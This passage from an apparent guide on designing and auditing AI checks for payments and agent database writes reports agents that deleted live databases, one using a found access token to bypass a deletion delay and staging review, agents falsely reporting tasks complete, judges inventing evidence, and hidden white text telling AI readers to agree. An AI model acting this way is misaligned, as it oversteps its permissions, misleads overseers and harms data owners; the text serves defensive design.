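The last two rows are calculated from the others. If the two sources had worked independently, they would have overlapped on about 86 stopped invoices in the first set and 187 in the blind set. The actual overlap was much smaller. The covariance in the formula for shared errors is negative here, whereas it was positive for two similar models.

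This may be partly due to how the developers made the invoices. If each bad invoice had a single fault, either in its figures or in its text, the code would catch the first kind and the model would catch the second. A fraudster who knows about both checks would try to avoid both kinds of fault.

The first set's result of zero missed invoices may also be too optimistic. Its 95% interval of 0 to 1.3% accounts only for chance, and the developers had added more checks after the blind set, perhaps in response to what they saw there. The blind set's miss rate of 4.8% (29 invoices) is a safer guide to performance on new cases.

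The combination also held more legitimate invoices, seven of 200 compared with the model's two. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 invoices were bad, the combination would hold about 350 legitimate invoices instead of 100, and would stop about 59 bad ones that would have been paid with the model alone. That is roughly four additional false alarms for each additional bad invoice stopped, which is worthwhile if a review costs 10 and a fraud costs 20,000. But because the test included only 200 legitimate invoices, the combination's true false-alarm rate could be anywhere between about 1.4% and 7%.

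Another hackathon result comes from redaction, the removal of personal data from documents before publication or sharing. The test used 300 synthetic documents containing 1,860 pieces of personal data. Rules found 38.7% of the pieces, and a small model found 57.7%. Handschuh and colleagues did not rerun this test either.

Even if the rules and the model had caught entirely different items, together they would have found only 96.4% of the personal data, leaving about 67 pieces in the documents. If their misses were unrelated, they would have found about 74%. Redaction is harder than stopping a payment because every name and address in a document must be removed, whereas one sign of fraud is enough to hold an invoice.

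Specialised tools do much better than these figures. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) lists ten published results for tools that detect personal data, with detection rates between 86% and 99.6%. The hackathon result is therefore poor evidence of what redaction software can achieve, but it shows that an operator shouldn't assume that combining the flags from two weak checks makes a strong one.

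*Online publication of court records* (2020) gives two reasons why rules fail at redaction. Some identifying details have no rule, and others appear in a form that the existing rule doesn't match. Both problems also occur with payments. A company may have no rule about pressure in a purpose line, or its rule may match the word "urgent" but miss "needs to go out before lunch". The paper also points out that rule writers have to anticipate every gap, because an attacker needs only one.

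### Should a rule be allowed to clear?

According to *Automatic error localisation for categorical, continuous and integer data* (de Waal, 2005), statistical offices treat records that break an edit rule as containing errors and all other records as free of errors. A payment system that did the same would release every payment that passed its rules, including those that would otherwise have gone to the manager.

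There are good reasons to let a rule release some payments but not give a model the same power. A person chose the rule and can find out in advance which payments it would release. A fraudster's message can lead a model to treat a payment as urgent, but it has no effect on a rule that compares two numbers.

A rule can also cap the loss. When a fraud could cost 20,000, the threshold for clearing was 1 in 2,000, and the company needed about 6,000 clean invoices to show that it met this threshold. If the company clears only invoices up to 500, the threshold becomes 1 in 50, and it needs only about 150 clean invoices.

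This argument would also support letting a model clear small invoices, since a mistaken clearance costs the same whether a rule or a model makes it. A company could reasonably let a model clear payments of up to 500 if it had measured the model's errors on them. The system would no longer be flag-only, and the error rate could rise after a model update or once a fraudster found wording that got past the model. The limit of 500, which is itself a rule, would still hold.

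Fraudsters can exploit a predictable rule, though. One who learns the limit can send a hundred invoices for 490 each and take 49,000 from the company. The rule for small invoices therefore needs a cumulative limit for each supplier and another for all new suppliers together, because the fraudster may invent several.

A more serious objection is that a rule depends on the data it receives. Suppose a rule releases an invoice if its amount matches the purchase order, and the agent enters the invoice amount. If the agent copies that figure from the order instead of the invoice, the rule compares the order with itself and always passes, so the agent has in effect cleared its own payment. Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that when a model extracts facts for rules to use, a plausible but wrong value can pass every test and needs a second reader. A rule should therefore clear a payment using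 only records that the agent can't write to, or values that someone has verified against the source.

Passing a rule-based check also shows only that the output meets that rule. Suppose the system holds a payment because Furui's account number differs from the supplier records. An employee phones Furui on a known number, confirms the change and updates the records. Code can then verify that the numbers match and lift that hold. If the second model has also flagged the purpose line, the payment should stay on hold, because a matching account number doesn't make the message less suspicious.

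A clearing rule is safest in the baseline, as a written exemption like the earlier one for small matching invoices, with the model check still applied to exempt payments. An invoice for 480 with the purpose line "do not call back" would meet every condition of the exemption but still wait for the manager if the model flagged it.

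## How are the checks arranged when an AI writes to a database?

If an AI agent stores a fraudster's account number in the supplier records, the rule that compares invoices with those records won't flag any later payments to the fraudster. A company that lets an agent change records therefore has to check each change before people or programs rely on it.

### What sets data writes apart

A wrong record misleads everyone who looks it up, while a wrong email misleads only its recipients. If Furui Bearings sends 30 invoices a year, one bad account number can divert 30 payments. Correcting the number doesn't bring the money back, and the company still has to find every payment and report that used the wrong one. *MemTX* (2026), a design for the stored memory of AI agents, includes a "cascading repair" for errors that spread this way.

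A bad value can also look normal. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields. Even the strongest models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions, through few but severe errors. That averages about 1.4% of the remaining content per interaction, which a reader could easily miss. A database with strict field types would reject only some of these errors.

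Many small writes can together do harm that is not apparent from any one of them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's actions until it can judge them together. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command in a folder where it was allowed to delete files. A check on the location would pass the command, and only the number of deletions revealed the problem. The system stopped all 45 risky tasks in the test, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built the tasks around risks that appear only when several steps are considered together, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use.

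Finally, some writes can't be undone, such as deleting records that have no backup.

### From proposal to commit

Suppose a letter arrives by email with new bank details for Furui. The agent reads it and fills in a form with the supplier's ID, the field to change, the current value, the new value and the letter's file number. The form goes into a staging table, a separate table for proposed changes. The agent can add rows to that table but has no permission to change the supplier records.

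A simpler design would list the company's rules in the agent's prompt and let it write the database command itself. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, tried this with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. Each model wrote commands for six changes, five times each. One rule was that a person's ID must be unique across three tables. When the prompt didn't mention the rules, none of the 60 commands checked anything. Many programmers would write the same plain commands and expect the database to enforce the rules.

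When the prompt listed the rules, 55 of the 60 commands included a check. But if the check failed, 40 of them would change nothing and report no error, so an agent could easily treat the write as successful. The other 15 would raise an error, but without suitable locks, two simultaneous writes can both pass such a check. Kalumin and Deshpande inspected the commands without running them, but their results still support putting the rules in the database, where they apply to every write.

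These rules are called constraints. In the staged design, they reject an account number with the wrong length or check digits before anyone spends time on it. Most databases can't enforce a constraint across several tables, though. If the company keeps domestic and foreign suppliers in separate tables, it needs other code to prevent the same supplier ID from appearing in both.

Next, fixed rules compare the old and new values. They can check whether the new account is in another country, whether another supplier already uses it, and how many suppliers' details the agent has tried to change that day. The daily count is the best protection against harm spread over many small writes.

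Ordinary code fetches the letter from storage, and the model check then compares the proposed change with it. This check covers only whether the letter gives this account number for this supplier.

The letter may contain text that the manager can't see. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Connecticut lawsuit in which one party hid white text on a white background in court filings, mostly to instruct any AI that read them to agree with him. The court wasn't using AI to decide the matter, so the text had no effect. The manager's screen should show all the text that the model received.

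A flagged change waits in the staging table for a person to review. An unflagged change follows its baseline route, which depends on the type of data. A supplier's new postal address might be written to the database automatically, but new bank details should still be held for a person, because a forged letter may contain nothing the model would flag.

The finance manager phones Furui on a number on file before the letter came, and then decides. Hopkins gives another court case that shows why an outside source matters. AI-generated transcripts carried the name and signature of a real transcriber who had not produced them. The opposing lawyers compared the transcripts with an independent one, found 39 discrepancies, and then contacted the transcriber.

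Once the manager approves, a separate program commits the change, making it permanent. This program contains no model and is the only one with permission to change supplier records.

The table follows three errors through these steps. In the first, the agent drops a digit. In the second, two suppliers write on the same morning, and the agent puts Hallam Castings' new account number on Furui's form. In the third, a criminal writes the letter in Furui's name and gives a real account number.

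| Step | Dropped digit | Hallam's number on Furui's form | Forged letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | Reject the change | Find nothing | Find nothing |
| Comparison of old and new values | – | Finds nothing, as Hallam's new number isn't on file yet | Finds nothing unusual |
| Model check | – | Flags the mismatch with Furui's letter | Probably raises no flag |
| Manager | – | Sees the mismatch and refuses | Learns by phone that Furui sent no letter |

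A manager who only rereads the forged letter, without phoning, will probably approve the change.

### When the approved version is not the one written

A careful review is useless if the program then writes something other than what was reviewed. In *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, another of Hopkins's examples, a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI-generated draft and prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected draft reached the court.

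The remedy is to fingerprint the approved change. When the manager approves, the program runs the supplier's ID, the old and new values and the letter through a hash function, which produces a short string that will almost certainly be different if even one digit changes. The commit program repeats the calculation just before writing and stops if the two strings differ. The manager's screen has to show exactly what the program fingerprints. Cordon also limits each approval to one action and a set period, so nobody can use an old approval months later.

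A fingerprint covers the command but not its side effects. Many databases have triggers, which automatically make further changes after a write. A trigger might copy Furui's new account number into a dozen scheduled payments, even though the manager approved a change to only one record.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system called EffectMatch built to deal with this. EffectMatch runs the change inside a transaction, a group of writes that the database can still cancel, and lists everything that changed. It commits the change only if that list matches the list of changes the application approved. The agent can't supply either list, because it would be vouching for its own work.

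In tests on 12 business tasks, EffectMatch rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault and allowed every clean run. The researchers chose the faults. The version for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, works only in a restricted configuration registered in advance, so a company with an old and complicated database may struggle to adopt it.

### When the record changes during the wait

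Suppose the agent proposes Furui's change on Monday, when the record is at version 17. On Tuesday a colleague blocks Furui because of a dispute, which creates version 18. On Wednesday the manager approves Monday's proposal without knowing about the block. A version check prevents the write:

```
UPDATE suppliers
SET    account = <new number>, version = 18
WHERE  id = 'Furui' AND version = 17
```

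The database changes the record only if the record is still at version 17. Otherwise the database changes no rows and reports no error, so the commit program has to read the number of changed rows and, if it is zero, return the case to the manager. The model check should then run again on the current record, and any earlier flag should stay in force.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with others on PostgreSQL by changing records just before an agent's write. Without a check at the moment of writing, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe. This figure depends on the mix of test cases and doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs. The version check let through no unsafe writes, but it blocked 80% of the writes that were still safe, because any change to a record raises its version number.

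A condition check tests only the facts that matter, such as whether Furui is blocked and still has the old account number, rather than the version. In the same test, it blocked no safe writes and stopped every unsafe write that its conditions covered. But it missed all five additional hazards that its conditions did not cover, while the version check stopped three of them. The version check is the better choice for bank details, because a needless second look takes little effort. A condition check suits records that change many times a day.

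Neither check detects a change in another table. Suppose the agent proposes deleting a supplier with no open invoices, and someone adds an invoice at the same moment. In a similar case tested by Zheng and colleagues, adding a search of the other table to the delete command failed in all 100 trials in which the two writes overlapped. Making both writers lock the same record first worked in all 100 and added only about 0.2 milliseconds to a deletion.

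The version number should come from the software that read the record. When the check relied on the number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the software kept the number. Most of the unsafe writes came from one small model, Phi-4-mini, which gave the wrong version number in 43.7% of its proposals. Larger models may copy the number more reliably, but having the software record it takes little effort.

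An agent may also retry a blocked write. In the same study, agents retried the unsafe write after 48.2% of blocks when told only that the version had changed, but after 1.6% when also told which condition had failed and what the current value was. In the staged design, a retry only creates another proposal, but clear refusals leave the manager with fewer of these to read.

### When a flag splits a batch

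Suppose Furui switches to a foreign bank, and the agent proposes a new account number, bank code and currency. If the check flags only the account number and the program writes the other two changes, Furui's record will combine the old account number with the new bank code and currency. The next payment may fail or go to the wrong account.

Related changes should be treated as one unit, so that a flag on any of them holds them all. A database transaction can do this for writes that take seconds, but it can't reasonably stay open for two days while a manager decides, because it may lock records that other people need. The changes should therefore wait together in the staging table, and the commit program should open a transaction only after the manager approves them.

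Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GitLake*, apply the same idea to large collections of data. Agents write to an isolated branch, which behaves like a copy, and people review the result. A final merge then makes either all the outputs visible or none of them. Several authors work for Bauplan Labs, a company in this field.

A false alarm on one change holds the whole batch, so larger batches are more likely to be held by mistake. If false alarms are independent and occur on 5% of correct changes, the check would hold 14% of correct batches with three changes and 64% of those with twenty. A batch should therefore contain only changes that depend on each other. The rule that counts an agent's changes must still count them across all its batches, or the agent could get past it by splitting 400 deletions into small groups.

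### When a retry writes twice

If a program sends a write and gets no answer, it can't tell whether the write went through. Setting Furui's account number to the same value twice does no harm, but creating the same payment twice may pay Furui twice.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services in 25,930 runs. When the first write had gone through and the agent could see it in the records, the strongest models repeated it in only 0.5% of runs. When it was still on its way, they repeated it in 56%, because they looked for it, found nothing and tried again. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete.

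Even by checking the records more carefully, an agent can't tell whether a missing write is lost or delayed. If it retries after ten minutes, it will write twice whenever the original takes longer than that to arrive, and if it never retries, the work will remain undone whenever the original is lost. Waiting fully solves the problem only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

A unique request key prevents duplicates if the program sends the same key with every attempt. The receiving system stores the key with the result. If the key arrives again, the system returns the stored result and does nothing else. When every service in Li's test accepted keys, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first attempt or changed it before retrying. When ordinary code attached the keys, 99% of runs carried out every action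 exactly once.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives another reason to leave keys to code. It offered GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two related models chose correctly every time, but a payment shouldn't depend on the wording of a label.

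*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent's ID, the type of action, its content and the time period. With payments, a retry just after the period ends gets a new key and may pay again, and two genuine payments of the same amount in one period share a key, so the bank would make only one of them. The staged design can use a better key, the number of the approved proposal, which stays the same through every retry and differs between two genuine proposals.

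### Before the write or after it

Holding a change costs time, so a company may prefer to write some flagged changes at once and review them later. Let r be the probability that a flagged change is wrong, g the harm it does per hour, t the number of hours until a person looks, and u the cost of undoing it. With w again for the cost of a delay, writing first is cheaper if

r × (g × t + u) < w.

Suppose the agent changes Furui's category from "metal goods" to "machine parts", and one flagged change in five is wrong. A wrong category costs 0.50 an hour until someone looks, which happens within four hours, and restoring the old value costs 1. A wrong change therefore costs at most 3, and writing before checking costs at most 0.60 on average, which is less than a delay cost of 1. If the agent instead changes the bank details and a payment of 20,000 goes out to the new account before anyone looks,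 the average loss at the same error rate is about 4,000. The company should therefore hold changes to bank details, deletions and anything that triggers a payment or an email until they have been checked. It can check categories, notes and internal labels after they are written.

A check that runs after the write isn't strictly flag-only, because the change has already taken effect. If the check replaces a review that a person would have done before the write, it is clearing changes.

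Writing before checking also requires a way to undo the change. The database has to keep the old values, delay deletions and record which programs have used the new value. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) distinguishes rolling back a change from compensating for it. Restoring Furui's category is a rollback, while asking a bank to return a payment is compensation, and the bank may not succeed.

An agent can also work freely on a branch and have its work checked before anyone relies on it. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) describes a prototype in which agents repair data pipelines, the programs that move and transform a company's data, with the help of branches and correctness checks. Tagliabue and Greco both work for Bauplan Labs, and the prototype is only a proof of concept.

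### Two deleted databases

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and that it deleted the database with one call to the cloud provider, Railway. Techzine reports that the agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details and tried to solve it without instructions.

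Abdelwahab gives the provider's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the entire Railway account. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the interface the agent used carried them out immediately. Early reports, such as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, said the backups were gone too. Railway later recovered the data, and Abdelwahab explains that the backups had only appeared to be unavailable. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the interface the agent used.

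Withholding write permission would have prevented this deletion. The agent's call would have bypassed rules, a model check and a manager. Railway already let users review staged changes before they took effect, and the agent bypassed that too. A company with a staging table therefore has to find and remove every other credential the agent could use, including forgotten ones stored on a disk.

The other case involved DataTalks.Club, which runs an online course platform. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) reports that DataTalks.Club's founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code to move a server. The agent ran destructive commands in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent was trying to remove duplicates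 it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours.

This agent needed permission to delete something, so removing that permission would have stopped the job too. A fixed rule that holds any deletion of a live database would have prevented the loss. A model check might have detected that the database wasn't one of the duplicates, but the rule is more reliable. Grigorev afterwards added deletion protection, more backups and daily tests of restoring them. None of these measures changed the agent.

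Backups don't always restore everything. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and the backups restored only part of the data.

People noticed all three incidents because the data was gone. A wrong account number in Furui's record could go unnoticed until Furui asks why nobody has paid it, so public reports probably undercount such errors.

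## How can an operator tell whether the check works?

Reviewers see only the outputs on hold, so they don't see the errors that the check misses. They can work out the check's precision, the share of flags that are right, but not its sensitivity, the share of errors it catches. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs a day, they get 610 flags, of which 120 are right. They would see the same queue whether the agents made 200 errors that day, of which the check caught 60%, or 1,200, of which it caught 10%.

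An empty queue is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the agents made no errors or that the check never flags anything. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) found that small models tended to answer "true", meaning compliant, even when they had detected violations. Running the check again doesn't show which is true. *The Stability Trap* (2026) describes judges that consistently gave a "compliant" verdict and invented evidence to support it.

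### Auditing unflagged outputs

The most direct remedy is to have someone audit a random sample of unflagged outputs for errors. If a fraction e of all unflagged outputs are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n audits is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. This is the same rule used earlier for cleared invoices. After 300 audits without an error, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its unflagged outputs are wrong.

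This is weaker than it sounds. The true rate in the example is 0.85%, or 80 errors a day, and 300 audits would still find none of them about 8% of the time. To convert an audit result into a sensitivity, let a be the number of correct flags a day and u the number of unflagged outputs. Then

s = a / (a + u × e).

If a check correctly flags 120 errors and leaves 9,390 outputs unflagged, and a random audit of 300 of the unflagged outputs finds no errors, the error rate among the unflagged outputs could still be just under 1% (the 95% upper bound). That would mean about 93 missed errors, so the audit shows only that the check catches more than about 56% of errors.

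Measuring the rate takes far more audits than showing that it is low. For a margin of m either way, with 95% confidence, the number is

n = 1.96² × e × (1 − e) / m².

An operator needs about 3,600 audits to measure a rate of 0.85% to within 0.3 percentage points, which would place the sensitivity between 53% and 70%. At four minutes each, the audits take 240 hours, or four hours a day for 60 working days. Some will take longer, because the auditor needs better evidence than the check had, such as a phone call to the supplier.

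A company needs fewer audits if it concentrates them where errors are likely and then corrects for the uneven sampling. Suppose the check's scores mark 1,390 of the 9,390 unflagged outputs as doubtful. The company audits 500 of these and 500 of the other 8,000, and finds 23 errors in the first group and one in the second. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 64 + 16 = 80 errors, or 0.85%. The margin of error is 0.43 percentage points, compared with 0.57 for 1,000 audits chosen at random.

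Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a refined version that also favours suspicious cases within each group. On digit images, 100 labels gave an estimate as precise as nearly 900 random ones would have. On credit-default data, 500 labels were equivalent to only about 710 random ones. The reduction in labelling depends on how well the scores predict errors, and errors in cases the scores rate as safe remain a problem. In the example above, one more error in the ordinary group would have raised the estimate from 80 to 96.

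A person already reviews the baseline cases, so they can also be used to audit the check. If the manager decides each case before seeing any flag, every error found in an unflagged case is one the check missed. But the baseline cases are usually the larger or riskier payments, so the check's miss rate on them may not apply to the rest.

### Estimates from a few human labels

A company with a small labelled set may hope to avoid most of this work. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use human labels to estimate how often a model judge errs in each direction, and then correct its overall verdicts. If the check flags a share φ of all outputs, their formula for the true error rate becomes

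p = (φ − f) / (s − f).

In the example, (0.061 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) gives the right answer, 2%. But if the company estimated f at 6% instead of 5%, the formula would give 0.2%, and at 4% it would give 3.8%. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labels can produce an interval less than 10 percentage points wide in one typical setting. An interval of that width is useful when a third of the outputs are wrong, but not when 2% are.

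Another method takes the error rate that people found in a random sample and adjusts it if the check flagged a larger or smaller share of the sample than of all outputs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this method more stable when the judge is poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares several such methods in simulations with roughly 20 to 200 labels. For the check in the example, the adjustment would cut the labels needed by only about a tenth, so these methods can't replace audits when errors are rare.

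### Planting errors

Measuring a sensitivity of 60% to within 10 points takes about 92 known errors. At an error rate of 2%, someone would have to examine about 4,600 outputs to find that many, so planting errors is much quicker.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) shows a good way to do this. It made three altered copies of each scientific paper. Each copy contained one error of each of four types, and each type was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. It also gave the reviewers the unaltered paper to measure false alarms. A company could do the same with old invoices, changing an account number in one copy and a due date in another. If the planted invoices go through the live system, the payment program needs a list of them, hidden from both models, so that it never pays one.

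Planted errors tend to be easier to catch than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models review hardware designs written as code. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 9 of 504 planted errors and 28 of 504 real ones. Other language models had made most of the real errors. Mahmud suggests that a planted error may change a single visible symbol, while a real one sits in plausible-looking code that a model generated.

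Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, found a larger gap between planted and real errors. They tested a score used to decide whether to withhold an AI system's answer to a database question. The check withheld 70% to 100% of answers with planted errors, depending on the type of error, but only 43.7% of the answers the system really got wrong. It also withheld 35.7% of correct answers, so it hardly distinguished right from wrong. It had already withheld at least a third of the answers chosen for planting before anyone altered them, so an operator should count a planted error as caught only if the check had not withheld the original answer.

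If a check misses blatant errors planted to test it, it has failed, but catching them all doesn't show how well it catches real ones. The company's correction history is a better test only if it includes errors that were found without the check flagging them, because the check will look nearly perfect when tested on errors it has already caught.

### Running the check silently first

In a shadow run, the check judges live outputs and the program records its verdicts without holding any flagged outputs. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), a guide to verifying AI-generated work, puts such a run at the top of its tests for new software, where it measures how often the old and new systems differ. For a flag-only check, the equivalent measure is the share of outputs that the check would have held but the baseline would not.

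Ten days of shadow running in the example would produce about 6,100 flags. Reviewing a random sample of 300 takes 20 hours and measures the precision to within about 4.5 percentage points. The company also learns how much staff time the flags will take, before anyone has to handle them. Because nobody sees the flags during the run, they can't influence the manager's ordinary decisions.

During the shadow run, about 120 wrong outputs that the check would have held take effect each day. They would also take effect if there were no check, but they are a reason to keep the run short. A shadow run also can't show how people will respond to flags. At Penda Health, the alerts at first made little difference to the clinicians who saw them.

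### How an evaluation can mislead

Handschuh and colleagues call a test *circular* if its cases or correct answers come from the model, prompt or developer under test, or if someone chooses the criteria after seeing the results. They recommend fixing the cases, answers and criteria before the first model call.

The labels are the easiest part to get wrong. If the checking model also audits the outputs it didn't flag, it will mostly repeat its earlier judgments and find almost no misses. Using a different model is better, but its labels still don't establish which outputs are correct. Venkat and Anjali had GPT-5.4 label GPT-5.1's answers, then did so again with a rebuilt version of the labelling system. The share of answers labelled correct rose from 72.9% to 82.6%, although the answers were the same.

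Bad labels can also make a check look worse than it is. Mahmud found that six of the 120 supposedly faulty designs worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the errors the models appeared to miss. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) verified its planted errors in database writes by applying each bad write and its correct version to the same copy of the database and comparing the results.

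Venkat and Anjali also show why the criteria should be set before the test. On their first set of questions, answers based on an empty query result were right at most 6.5% of the time, so an empty result looked like an excellent reason to withhold an answer. Before running a second set, they predicted that such answers would be at least 30 points less accurate than average. The gap was only 19.6 points, and 73% of these answers were right. A company that had adopted the rule after the first test would have withheld mostly correct answers on the second set.

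Reviewers who know what the check flagged tend to agree with it. Suppose they accept one in ten of the 490 false alarms as a real error, and auditors notice only half of the 80 errors in outputs they know to be unflagged. The company would then count 169 correct flags and 40 misses, and report a sensitivity of 81% instead of the true 60%. It can avoid this by mixing flagged and unflagged outputs and hiding the check's verdicts until the reviewers have recorded their own.

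A flag can also be right by luck. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models Mahmud tested, flagged 74% of the faulty designs but named the real fault in only 41%. It also rejected 41% of the correct designs. Reviewers should therefore record whether both the flag and its stated reason were right.

### After something changes

The error rates an operator measures for a check apply only to the models and work it was tested on. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. A supplier upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool's automated judges, and the share of outputs that passed a test of factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate before they could tell that the drop came from a change in the judge rather than in the outputs.

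*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether the outputs or the check has changed. The operator keeps a fixed set of old outputs with human labels and regularly runs the check on them. If the check flags more live outputs but its verdicts on the fixed set stay the same, the outputs have changed. Different verdicts on the fixed set mean that the check itself has changed.

The fixed set can't show whether the check still suits new work. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with people because users behave differently or a policy has changed. Replacing the first model can have the same effect. Fiedler measured a judge's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, it scored 0.382 on one model's answers and 0.094 on another's. In one comparison, applying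 the correction derived from one model's answers to both models made the better model look worse.

An upgrade to the agents' model can also remove mainly the errors that the check was good at catching. Suppose the check used to catch 120 of the agents' 200 daily errors, and the new model avoids 110 of those 120 but only 10 of the 80 that the check missed. The agents now make 80 errors a day and the check catches 10 of them, so its sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 12.5%. The company is better off with the new model, but the old estimate of the check's sensitivity is now far too high.

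The operator should therefore repeat the audits after any change to either model, the prompt, the threshold or the documents the check receives. When replacing the checking model, the operator can run both versions for a while and hold an output if either one flags it. Smaller changes need regular monitoring. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly sample of about 300 texts, including ones the judge had let through unrevised. If the judge agrees with the majority of human raters much less than a typical rater does, the team retunes it. A person must approve the new instructions, and the team keeps the old ones in case it needs to restore them.

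### What to log

| Record for each output | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Baseline route | Showing that the check cleared nothing |
| Versions of both models, the prompt and the threshold | Knowing which estimates still apply |
| The check's own reply, or the fact that the call failed | Telling silence from an outage |
| The reviewer's decision, and whether it came before the flag was visible | Measuring precision and the flag's influence |
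| Any audit result or error discovered later | Measuring sensitivity |

The check's own reply can be lost if the program stores only the final decision. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) examined a system for care reports with 69 planted errors. The system did not record what the detector had reported independently, so nobody could tell from its records how many of the errors the detector had caught.

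### When to retune or remove the check

With the earlier figures (each flag costs 4 and each correct one saves 80), the check saves more than it costs if more than 5% of its flags are right. When 19.7% are right, it saves 9,600 a day and costs 2,440. After the upgrade described above, only about 10 of 506 daily flags would be right, so it would save 800 a day and cost 2,024. One day's reviews would be enough to show this, since the 95% interval for the precision would be about 1% to 4%, entirely below the 5% threshold.

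A check with low sensitivity can still be worth keeping. One that catches only 20% of the errors but wrongly flags just 0.1% of correct outputs would produce about 50 flags a day, 40 of them right. The benefit of catching those errors would far outweigh the effort of reviewing the flags, although the absence of a flag would be very weak evidence that an output is correct.

A check should catch far more errors than random flagging, which catches 10% of the errors if it flags 10% of the outputs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to detect agents that wrongly report a task as finished. At a flag rate of 10%, the best model judge caught 13% of these cases, while a small conventional classifier caught 72% and took about a millisecond per case. On those figures, an operator should replace the judge with such a classifier unless audits show that the judge catches enough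 cases the classifier misses.

Retuning may be enough to fix a check that raises too many false alarms. Rohlfs and colleagues changed the instructions and models of MagicSchool's judges, and for most of them required several runs to agree before raising a flag. On their test cases, the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 48.9%, and the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43. They had tuned the judges on those same cases, so the result may be too favourable. The judges also caught all 570 severe failures written for the test, but nobody measured how many ordinary failures they missed.

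Requiring all runs to agree before flagging a payment would be risky. If each of five independent runs catches an error with probability 0.9, all five catch it only 59% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues use this method to help staff improve products and say it would not suit front-line moderation. A payment check needs a new threshold or a better question instead, and the company should measure the result on cases it didn't use for tuning.

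After a flag-only check is switched off, new outputs are handled as they would be without it. If the company has cut back its human review because of the check, it has to restore that review before switching the check off. Outputs already on hold should stay on hold until a person decides what to do with them.
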